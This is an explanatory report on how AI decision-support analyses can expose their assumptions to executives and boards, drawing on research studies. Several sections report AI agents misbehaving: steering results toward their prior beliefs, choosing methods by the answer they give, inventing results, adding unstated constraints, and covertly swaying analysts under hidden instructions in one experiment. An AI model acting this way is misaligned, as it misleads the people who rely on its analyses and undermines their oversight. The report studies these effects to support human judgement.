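# How AI recommendations can show their assumptions to the leaders who decide on them

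## What a leader needs to see in an AI recommendation

An AI decision-support system analyses a question or recommends a choice, and a person or a board then makes the decision. Companies have built decision-support software since the 1970s to help managers with problems that no fixed rule settles, such as whether to enter a market or close a plant. A fully automated system can block a suspicious card payment without anyone's approval, but when an AI recommends that a bank close a branch, someone has to approve the closure and may have to defend that decision years later. The recommendation depends on things that the AI measured, guessed or took from an older document, and the person who approves it often sees few of them.

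### Scores and written analyses

AI recommendations come from two kinds of model. A predictive model learns from past cases and uses the same types of input each time to score a new one, such as the probability that a borrower defaults or that a customer cancels next month. A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text. Given a question and some documents, it can write a market analysis that ends in a recommendation. An agent is a language model that takes many steps, such as searching for data, running calculations and opening files, before it writes up the result.

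The people who build a predictive model choose its training cases, its inputs and the outcome it predicts, and those choices apply to every score it produces. A specialist can review them once, and that review holds until the model or the world around it changes. A language model makes new assumptions in each analysis. It may take the size of a market from one report on Monday and from another on Tuesday, so a clean review of Monday's analysis doesn't guarantee that Tuesday's is sound. A recommendation can also involve both kinds of model, since an agent can run a predictive model and base a page of argument on its score.

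Firms use both language models and predictive models. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 41% used language models to generate text, and around 30% used machine learning to process data, a category that includes predictive models. In a typical working week, 28% of the executives said they did not use AI at all, 41% said they used it for up to an hour, and 7% for more than five hours. The average was 1.5 hours.

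Central banks and a university ran these panels, so the figures are more reliable than those of the usual vendor poll. But they cover AI use of any kind and count an hour spent tidying emails the same as an hour spent on an acquisition. They are also becoming outdated, since the British executives' average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year and has probably kept rising.

In a second survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 financial executives, most of them in the United States, why their firms had invested in AI. Better decision-making and management scored 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, third among nine motives and not far behind production efficiency at 2.9. The executives also counted faster decisions among the main benefits. Neither survey shows how often leaders have acted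 on an AI's recommendation, but both describe people who have AI tools available and a reason to use them for decisions.

### The leader's position

A model developer wants to know whether a system performs well over thousands of cases, and can check the code and test results. An analyst is responsible for one piece of work, and can rerun it or spend an afternoon on a number that looks odd. The chief executive who receives the result may have twenty minutes for it, no access to the code and no practical way to rerun the analysis. The workplace researcher Brian Elliott, interviewed in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026), says executives are under pressure to answer a lot of questions very quickly, and AI is good at giving them the executive summary.

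Board members are even further from the original analysis. They depend almost wholly on management, the people they are supposed to oversee, for operational data (International Bar Association, *The rise of AI board members*). An AI analysis that reaches a board has probably passed through an analyst and an executive, and the director may then shorten it again. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) surveyed 777 board members. Of those who used AI in board work, 40% used it to pre-read or summarise board papers and 19% used it for strategic scenarios. The true shares are probably lower, because the respondents chose to take part and were keener on AI than most, and a board-software firm co-published the study.

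Most directors do not think a summary is enough. In a survey by the Institute of Directors in Ireland, reported by Irish Tech News, 76% of respondents wanted AI summaries of board papers only as a supplement to their own reading, and 6% thought they could rely on them as a primary tool. In practice, directors may rely on summaries more than these answers suggest when they are short of time before a meeting.

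Leaders who have less time to read a recommendation are no less responsible for the decision. The Australian Institute of Company Directors notes in *AI use by directors and boards* that only natural people can be directors under Australian law, and that the community expects humans to make decisions this important. Board members seem to agree. In the Norwegian survey, 53% were comfortable with AI supporting decisions and 13% with AI making them.

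Leaders most need to see the assumptions behind an AI recommendation when the decision is a one-off, such as a launch or a merger. They have no comparable track record to judge the AI by, and they learn whether its advice was right long after the money has been spent, so the assumptions are most of what they can examine in time. For some other decisions, a good track record is nearly enough. If an AI advises a shop on how much milk to order, the shop learns within days whether the advice was right, and after a year it has hundreds of results.

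Leaders also know things that never entered the analysis. A chief executive may have heard that a partner firm is looking for a buyer, but she can use that knowledge in the decision only if she can see that one of the numbers depends on the partner. A recommendation should therefore show the assumptions that its reader might be able to correct. This is a better argument for showing assumptions than a general appeal to transparency, which gives no way to choose among them.

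### A service launch

An invented case makes this concrete. An AI recommends that a company launch a new service, at a cost of $10 million. Its analysis forecasts 40,000 customers, each of whom brings in $100 of margin a year (what is left of the customer's payments after the cost of serving that customer) for three years:

40,000 customers × $100 a year × 3 years = $12 million

The gain is $2 million after subtracting the $10 million cost. The customer number comes from a survey, the margin from a signed contract, and the three years from an older product. Of these figures, the leader's one-page summary includes only the $2 million.

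A premise is any statement on which a recommendation depends. The 40,000 customers, the $100 margin, the three years and the cost are all premises. An assumption is a premise that the analysis treats as true although nobody has established it. The customer number is an assumption because no one has bought anything yet, and so is the three-year figure because it describes a different product. A contract supports the margin, but it establishes only what the two sides agreed. The analysis also assumes, fairly safely, that both will keep to the contract for three years.

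| Premise | Value | Source | What a reader would want to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 40,000 | A survey | Who answered, and whether they promised to buy or only liked the idea |
| Margin per customer | $100 a year | A signed contract | How long the terms run, and who can reopen them |
| Time a customer stays | 3 years | An older product | Whether the new service will attract the same sort of customer |

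A critical assumption is one that would reverse the recommendation if it were false. The assumption that customers stay three years is critical, because if they left after two, they would bring in only $8 million and the company would lose $2 million. However, if the service drew a few hundred fewer customers than the forecast 40,000, that figure would be false but the advice to launch would still stand. Deciding whether an assumption is critical therefore takes judgement about how far off it could plausibly be, as well as arithmetic.

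How critical an assumption is doesn't depend on how well the evidence supports it, so even a shaky guess may make no difference to the outcome. A leader with twenty minutes should spend them on the assumptions that are both critical and poorly supported. In the launch example, those are the customer number and the three years, and neither appears in the recommendation.

An explanation format is the form in which the reasons for a recommendation are presented, such as a summary, list, table or argument map. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, brings together several ways researchers have classified these formats. One is by medium, which can be visual, verbal or analytic (numbers and charts). Another is by the question the explanation answers. For the launch, a "why" explanation would give the case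 for going ahead, a "why not" explanation would give the reasons against a smaller trial in one city, and a "what if" explanation would show the result if customers left early.

The second scheme is more useful for a leader. Most summaries answer only "why", and a reader can find that answer convincing without learning what would have to go wrong for the recommendation to fail. But no format ensures that this information is included, since a writer can leave the three years out of a table as easily as out of a paragraph.

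### Four tests of an assumption

An assumption is inspectable when a reader can find it, check it against evidence, change it, and see how the change affects the recommendation. A document can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

To find an assumption, the reader has to come across it in the time available and recognise it as an assumption. The one-page summary of the launch fails this test, so the other tests do not matter for its reader. A line on page 38 of an appendix may not pass either, because an analyst will reach it but a board member probably will not. Wording also matters. "Customers stay for three years" reads like a fact, whereas "we assume that customers will stay as long as they did with the older product" shows the reader that there is something to question.

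The hardest assumptions to find are those about which options to consider. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), the strategist Alexandra Dobra-Kiel argues that a person can test three options rigorously and never ask whether they were the right three. She also thinks AI is better at producing alternatives within a given framing of a problem than at exposing the assumptions behind that framing. Her article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements of this, but the launch example shows how a leader could miss an option. If the AI compared launching only with not launching, a careful reader could verify every number and still never think of the trial in one city.

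To check a figure, a leader needs its source and enough detail to judge it. Checking means confirming both that the source contains the figure and that the figure supports the way the analysis uses it, but people tend to stop after the first step. For example, if an analysis uses a survey to forecast 40,000 sales, a reader might find that number in the survey and be satisfied, even though the respondents had only ticked a box marked "interested", which is a poor forecast of sales. A leader can leave the checking to someone on the staff, provided that the document shows where to look.

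Changing an assumption means entering a different value, which many otherwise good documents don't allow. A printed report may list all three inputs with their sources but give the reader no way to try two years instead of three. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite found that static explanations still predominate, though researchers are working on interactive designs, some of which let the user simulate a different input. A spreadsheet with a labelled cell for each assumption lets the reader change the values, but it can still fail the previous test if a cell contains 40,000 with no explanation of that figure.

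The last test is whether the leader can see how changing an assumption affects the recommendation itself, not just an intermediate figure. If she changes three years to two and sees the income fall from $12 million to $8 million, she still has to remember the $10 million cost to realise that the advice has changed from "launch" to "do not launch". A good display would show her that change directly.

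It is harder to change only one assumption in a written analysis than in a spreadsheet, where editing one cell leaves the other inputs alone. If a leader asks a language model to redo its analysis with a two-year stay, the customer forecast may change too, perhaps because the model searched again and found another survey. The new recommendation may be sensible, but she cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the shorter stay. To learn that, she needs to see the old and new results side by side, with everything else unchanged.

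## How AI analyses come to rest on unstated assumptions

To forecast 40,000 customers for the new service, the AI had to decide what counts as a customer, whose survey answers to use, what to compare the launch with and what the company wanted from it. The request probably specified few of these. A human analyst would have to fill the same gaps, and might do so just as sensibly. The assumptions go unstated because the code runs and the report reads well whether or not they are written down.

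### Outcomes, cases and comparisons

The choice of what to measure can determine the answer. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for one American stock-market fund and asked them, among other things, how its trading volume had changed. The middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent counted volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. When a fund's price rises, its dollar volume can rise while its share volume falls. Both counts are correct, but a reader told only that "volume rose" doesn't know which one the agent used.

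The choice of cases can have a similar effect. If the launch survey went only to existing customers, who already like the company, the forecast would probably be higher than if the survey had gone to strangers. The choice of comparison matters too. The $2 million is a gain over not launching, and other uses of the money might bring in more.

### Guesses about what the asker wants

People also leave a lot out of their requests. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which writes reports with citations. It examines 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final question contained something missing from the original. The researchers had most often left out a limit such as a period, place or population (45% of the 176),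 followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%). The sample is small and excludes requests that worked the first time, so these figures show what people omit but not how often.

Wen and colleagues then removed such details from standard test questions and ran three agents on them. The agents often went ahead without asking for the missing information, even when they had recognised the gap. Their searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. The answers met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A leader's staff could therefore check every citation in such a report and find nothing wrong, even though the report answers the wrong question.

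An AI can also add requirements that the user never set. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) distinguishes what a user states from what a model infers or assumes. In its example, a parent wants a family car and would accept an SUV or a minivan. If the model narrows this to "SUV only", it removes suitable cars before the comparison starts. Similarly, a remark that winters are harsh doesn't mean the car must have all-wheel drive. In business, an AI could turn a remark that cash is tight into a rule that excludes every option over $5 million.

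Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens. Hallak and colleagues built an automatic check for background beliefs presented as if they came from the user. It flagged 41 of 100 car recommendations from GPT-5.4 and none from Claude Opus 4.8. But the check relies on how a response labels its own statements, and the researchers haven't calibrated it against human judgement. The flags are therefore useful for choosing which answers to inspect, but they don't measure an error rate.

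### When past decisions shape the data

Other assumptions concern how the data was produced, and these are hard to spot because every record may be accurate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested how language models handle "decision dependency", in which past decisions changed the outcomes in the data.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) uses child-welfare screening as its main example. It reports that American agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about child abuse and neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means opening an investigation, or to screen it out. Agencies in several states have developed models, trained on past calls, to help with this choice. The worker needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody steps in.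 But the records show what happened after a worker had decided, and many screened-in families received help.

X stands for what the agency knows when it decides, such as the child's age and number of earlier referrals. Y is the recorded outcome, which is 1 if someone refers the child again within six months and 0 if not. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have without an investigation, and Y(1) is the outcome with one. E means the average, and the vertical bar means "given".

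E[Y | X] is therefore the re-referral rate in the records for children with features X, under whatever the workers decided. E[Y(0) | X] is the rate the same children would have had if the workers had screened them all out. Suppose that workers screened in a share p of these children, and that their choices among children with the same X were as good as random. Then:

E[Y | X] = p × E[Y(1) | X] + (1 − p) × E[Y(0) | X]

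The recorded re-referral rate matches the rate without an investigation only if nobody investigated these families or if investigating made no difference on average. Zhang and Coston estimate that in one real county, where workers chose about half of all calls for investigation, the re-referral rate would be 20% with an investigation and 30% without one. The recorded rate is therefore 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 25%.

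An error of five points for every child would leave the ranking of cases intact. The ranking breaks down when workers intervene much more often for some families than for others, as in this invented case:

| | Type A families | Type B families |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100 | 100 |
| Cases that workers screened in | 90 | 10 |
| Re-referral rate with an investigation | 10% | 10% |
| Re-referral rate without one | 50% | 20% |
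| Re-referrals in the records | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 18 = 19 |

A model trained on all the records would estimate the risk at 14% for type A and 19% for type B. But without an investigation, the risks are 50% and 20%. An agency that followed the model's scores would screen out the families that its investigations had helped most. The usual accuracy test would not catch the mistake, because the model predicts the records correctly.

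One fix is to train the model only on the cases that workers screened out. For type A, 5 of those 10 children had another referral, which gives the correct 50%, and for type B it was 18 of 90, or 20%. This fix assumes that each type includes some screened-out children (overlap) and that those children resemble the screened-in children with the same recorded features (conditional ignorability). The second assumption could easily be wrong. If workers screened out the ten type A cases because the callers sounded calm, which the data doesn't record, those children were probably safer than the other ninety, which would make 50% too low. Nobody could tell this from the data, but an experienced call worker might know it.

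### How eleven models handled the problem

Zhang and Coston tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. They used three settings: child welfare, a healthcare programme for patients with complex needs, and a job-training programme. In each setting, they gave every model seven prompts, 30 times each, and had it write code for a predictive model.

The barest prompt gave the task, a description of the data and ten sample rows. Its child-welfare version mentioned that screened-in families received services, so the clue was there. Three prompts described in ordinary language how the intervention might change outcomes, two of them also specifying the risk to predict. Another gave the target and an assumption in formal notation, and another told the model to train only on untreated cases, meaning people who had not received the intervention. The last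 prompt combined the notation with that instruction. A language model scored the responses, and its verdicts on the code almost always agreed with a human author's. This table shows how often the code fitted the intended target under three of the prompts:

| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and data only | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Task and data only | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
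| With the setting described | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| With the setting described | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| With the procedure given | Older | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| With the procedure given | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because they may have learned from decades of economists' writing about that dataset. A company's private sales records have no such literature, so the other two columns are probably a better guide to business use. The 51% for older models in child welfare combines two very different sets of results. With the setting described, three of the six models wrote suitable code in 89 of 90 attempts, and the other three did so in only 2 of 90.

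Many responses mentioned the problem without fixing it. When the newer models had no guidance, 57% of their child-welfare responses explained that investigations affect the recorded outcomes but provided code that did not account for this. The figure was 40% in healthcare and 14% in employment. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the response also included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without an investigation. That warning helps people who read the text, but a call worker who sees only the resulting scores would not see it.

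Even suitable code depends on assumptions, such as that screened-out children resemble screened-in children. When the prompt told the models to train only on untreated cases, just 2.4% of the older models' suitable responses and 21.1% of the newer models' stated at least one assumption behind that procedure. When the prompt only described the setting, the newer models stated an assumption much more often, in 309 of the 431 responses that the researchers could score. Describing the setting therefore fixed almost all of the newer models' code, but more than a quarter of the scored responses still stated no assumption. The rate also varied widely. It was 133 of 139 in child welfare, while one model, GPT-6 Sol, stated an assumption in only 2 of 30 employment responses.

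A likely reason for the low rates is that a model given a procedure has no choice of its own to justify. The person who wrote the instruction made the assumption, and the response applies it. An organisation that standardises its prompts to get the right calculation may therefore record fewer assumptions. It can avoid this by stating them in the prompt. When Zhang and Coston did so, the newer models nearly always repeated them. Repeating an assumption is easy, though, and the scoring did not require a response to discuss whether the assumption was likely to hold.

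Solving this problem leaves others in place. The healthcare models predicted cost, which is an imperfect stand-in for medical need. Zhang and Coston mention a widely used algorithm that also predicted cost instead of need. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

### One dataset, opposite conclusions

Zhang and Coston chose their target in advance, so they could judge whether code matched it. Many questions allow several defensible analyses, and human experts disagree about them too. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026), at least five independent analysts reworked each of 100 published studies. All the analysts of a study reached the original result in only about a third of cases, according to *Same Data, Different Results*, from the Max Planck Institute for the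 Study of Crime, Security and Law.

AI agents show the same kind of spread. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run with four language models on three datasets. The agents examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their ideology. The researchers specified exactly which quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. Even among the runs that passed, the estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive.

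The instructions could also steer the results. The researchers used five versions of the prompt, from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged the agent to hunt for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two versions, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

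In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that giving an AI agent a belief could be enough to change the result it reported. They tested four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 agents the opposing one, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions, and the average gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

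Belief may have mattered more in Miao and colleagues' study than in Bertran and colleagues' because the agents searched more. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they tried more models, and again when each agent chose one result to report. Bertran and colleagues did not require such a long search. They also defined the quantity to estimate more strictly, but that is a less likely explanation, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they fixed that quantity too.

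Miao and colleagues also traced the conclusions to particular choices. Analyses of the immigrant population already in a country (the stock) leaned heavily towards concluding that immigration reduces support for welfare, while analyses of new arrivals (the flow) leaned the other way. Agents given a pro-immigration belief used flows more often. Either measure is easy to defend, so a reviewer who sees only the final report has little to object to. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. A leader could therefore send two opposite recommendations for expert review and have both approved.

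### Beliefs that came with the model

An AI agent's existing beliefs can affect its analysis even if nobody writes them into the prompt. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) first found that four AI agents all rated alcohol as a more likely cause of throat cancer than Covid-19 vaccination. Yang then gave them artificial patient records in which an exposure raised the risk of cancer, and changed only whether that exposure was labelled alcohol or vaccination. Three of the four agents consistently concluded that the exposure caused cancer when the label was alcohol, but not when it was vaccination. Across 1,800 such analyses in medicine, election fraud and military forecasting, the agents' conclusions generally moved towards their earlier beliefs.

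In the medical task, the result depended heavily on whether the agent adjusted for doctor visits and medication that came after the exposure, which can remove part of a real effect. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred this adjustment in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs. An agent might have a medical reason to treat the two exposures differently, so Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. With this dataset, GLM-5.2 preferred the adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs, whereas with the first it had preferred the adjustment more often for the vaccine. It seems to have chosen its method according to the result the method gave. The pattern was weaker in some agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the adjustment in either dataset.

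Prior knowledge is often useful, because a surprising claim should require stronger evidence than a familiar one. But a leader who commissions an analysis to learn what the company's own data show gets a mixture of the data and the model's prior assumptions, and can't tell them apart. Yang didn't test business questions, but a model could plausibly interpret the launch survey more favorably if the service resembled products it associates with success.

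Clearer instructions reduced the label's influence but did not eliminate it. GLM-5.2's analyses attributed harm to the exposure 88 percentage points more often when it was labeled alcohol than when it was labeled vaccination. The gap fell to 72 points when Yang specified the effect to estimate, and to 54 when the instructions also identified which measurements came after the exposure.

Repeating an analysis can reveal hidden choices. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the defensible choices in a published study, another rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the remaining combinations and a fourth checks the work. They tested it on ten management-journal studies and found that the published texts mostly didn't mention the choices that could most easily overturn the studies' conclusions. Each study took hours of computing and cost tens of dollars, which is little compared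 with a $10 million launch.

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it looks. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams do. Written reviews by other AIs hardly changed the spread of the agents' answers. The spread shrank when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but mostly because they imitated those reports. Adding a human analyst may not restore the variety, since analysts often adopt the choices their agent tends to make. If all 150 agents had measured trading volume in dollars, their answers would have been almost identical, and nothing in them would have shown that counting shares gave a different result.

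## How assumptions drop out between the analysis and the decision

In *Organizations* (1958), the management theorists James March and Herbert Simon described how conclusions move up through an organisation while the evidence for them stays behind. They called this "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on only the inference, so the next person can't check it and has to take it more or less as it stands. The customer forecast for the new service might change like this on its way to the board (the wording is invented):

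| Document | What it contains about customers |
|---|---|
| The agent's working notes | Between 25,000 and 55,000 customers, depending on how many of the people who said they were interested go on to buy |
| The analyst's report | About 40,000 customers, according to a survey |
| The executive's memo | 40,000 customers |
| The board's summary | An expected gain of $2 million |

With 25,000 customers, the service would bring in $7.5 million over three years and the company would lose $2.5 million. The working notes therefore contain a reason to hesitate that is missing from the board's summary, although nobody wrote anything untrue.

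Organisations need this kind of shortening, and AI has given them more to shorten. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees of the AI company would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic, but any analyst who runs several at once will have to skim.

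March and Simon pointed out that someone who receives only a conclusion has to judge it by its source, using what she knows of that source's biases. A chief executive can do this with a head of sales whose forecasts always run high, but she can't easily do it with an AI agent. Yang notes that the beliefs guiding an agent's choices rarely enter the decision record, and that these beliefs may differ from those its user expects. So the executive relies on the analyst, who worked with the agent and could have overruled it.

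### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested how often analysts overrule an agent. All three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic published a shorter account, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, on 27 October 2026. The researchers recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, which means estimating what an intervention changed. Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Participants had to estimate whether an advisory programme had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and then recommend extending or ending the programme.

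The analysts faced four choices, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Instructions hidden from the analysts told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, to leave the data alone and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The options below come from Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the percentages come from a news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

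| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms after adjusting for their differences | Compare how farms changed over time | 82% |
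| Farms covered | The whole membership | Only the enrolled farms | 81% |

These choices can change the result, as the choice between dollars and shares did for the fund's trading volume. For example, if the advisers persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, yield per hectare could rise while yield per dollar fell.

Across all four choices, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's effect, because some analysts would have picked the same option anyway. The coin flip allows a better measure. About 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it, compared with about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, so the agent's preference shifted the choice by 72 percentage points.

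The analysts could easily have ended up with the agent's whole method. If each analyst's four choices were independent, the rates in the table would mean that about 55% of analysts took the agent's option every time, compared with about 6% by chance. The real share is probably above 55%, because some people are more inclined to go along with the agent than others.

The agent often had no opposing view to overcome. In 77% of the decisions, it gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

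But the agent also swayed analysts who had already stated a view. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% roughly shows how often analysts change their minds without opposition, so most of the switching came from the agent's disagreement.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a sound argument is not a failure of judgement when either option is defensible. That is fair to the analysts, but the agent would have argued just as well for the other option if the coin had landed differently, and it rarely explained why a competent specialist might prefer that option. The analysts judged one argument without comparing it with its rival, and the executive who receives their work would probably assume they had compared the two.

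### The smaller effect on the recommendation

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, again at random, but had less influence here. When it argued for extending the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it argued for the alternative. In the main statistical model, the effect was 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. TecnoAndroid adds that an unadjusted comparison gave a p-value of 0.037, and that both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass. Fifty people are too few to settle whether the agent had a direct effect of this size.

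The effect was probably smaller because the analysts had now estimated how much the programme raised productivity and could compare that estimate with a threshold of 3–4%. When the estimate was clearly above or below the threshold, the agent's arguments could do little to sway them.

The estimate, however, depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's assigned preferences on those choices to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the programme. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent can therefore do a lot to determine a recommendation without arguing for it, and one of these analysts could honestly tell an executive that the AI hadn't talked her into hers.

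### What the analyst can tell the executive

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. But when they explained those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because people who have to justify a method will naturally talk about the method, and they can leave out the agent without denying its influence. Either way, the executive can't tell from a written justification which reasons began with the agent.

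Asking people directly how much the AI influenced them doesn't help much either. On the final questionnaire, 52% of respondents rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who said it played the leading role. People who had followed the agent's preference every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

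People behaved this way long before AI agents existed. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave property listings with manipulated prices to estate agents and to students. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, and the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed the students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

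Usage data seem more reassuring, but they may overstate how much users decide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. But a transcript shows who announced a decision, and an analyst who types "let's use yield per hectare" may be accepting a suggestion from ten minutes earlier. It is also unclear whether a choice such as how to weight farms would count as planning or as carrying out the work. The findings are weaker evidence about analyses for a board because most of the sessions involved building, fixing or running software.

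An analyst's doubts can also disappear before she writes anything down. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always reply that they didn't know. When an AI offered suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, far fewer people said "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Payment for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Suggestions that are always wrong are an extreme case, but reasonable ones could have the same effect. An analyst who would have written "we have no good evidence on how long customers will stay" might write "three years" after an agent supplies that figure.

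### What a sign-off is worth

Three of the 50 people who had an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to do the same task without AI. Those without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. The experiment doesn't show that analysts have stopped catching mistakes. It also can't show that the agent prevented errors, because the people without AI had chosen to work that way and were less experienced on average. The results do fit the idea that working with an agent can produce competent analysis, which is partly why the problem is hard to see. Turner makes the point that data analysis in general can look sound while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

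Most reviews look for errors, and a defensible choice isn't an error. An analyst's approval is therefore decent evidence that the calculation is right, but much weaker evidence that a second person considered the alternatives.

It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary work. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences so they could measure the effect, and they tested one model on a single task with artificial data. They registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. An analyst who has worked in her company's market for ten years would probably have firmer views about how long customers stay, although the participants who switched 60% of the time also had views of their own.

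Agents also have preferences when nobody assigns them any. KIberblick describes a further test in which an agent without instructions picked the same five options in 91% of its runs. Such an agent may influence an analyst less if it argues less insistently, but it would push nearly every analyst in the same direction. A chief executive who asks two teams for separate analyses may then get two analyses shaped by the same preferences. This risk was still limited in science in early 2026, when Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 20% of 1,260 social scientists used coding agents in their work. The risk is much greater in a company that gives all its analysts the same agent.

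As a simple precaution, the analyst can write down her own choices before she opens the agent. In the launch example, she might note that she expects customers to stay two years. If her report later uses three, the executive can ask what changed her mind. The executive can also ask what the recommendation would have been under the option the analyst rejected. Neither step is worth the trouble for every choice, so an organisation has to decide which ones need a person's own judgement and leave time for it.

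### Qualifications that summaries leave out

A summary can remove an assumption even when the analyst stated it carefully in her report. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested this with scientific texts in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that were broader than the research supported. A finding that a drug helped the patients in one trial might become the claim that the drug helps patients, so the reader can no longer see that the evidence comes from a particular group.

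Most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested broadened the findings they summarised, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

Companies have since moved to newer models, so these percentages are a poor guide to summaries written today. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so the problem may not have gone away as models became more capable. Business documents may also differ from research papers. A scientific abstract usually says whom the researchers studied, whereas a market analysis may mention only in one sentence on page 12 that its survey covered just existing customers, which a summary could easily omit.

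The effect on a decision depends on which qualification disappears. "Existing customers told us they would probably buy" and "customers will buy" could both lead to the same sales forecast of 40,000, and the second is easier to read. But if new customers are half as likely to buy, the second version omits the fact that would have stopped the launch, that the answers came from existing customers. A model that writes a summary without information about the board's decision has little basis for distinguishing such a qualification from a harmless detail.

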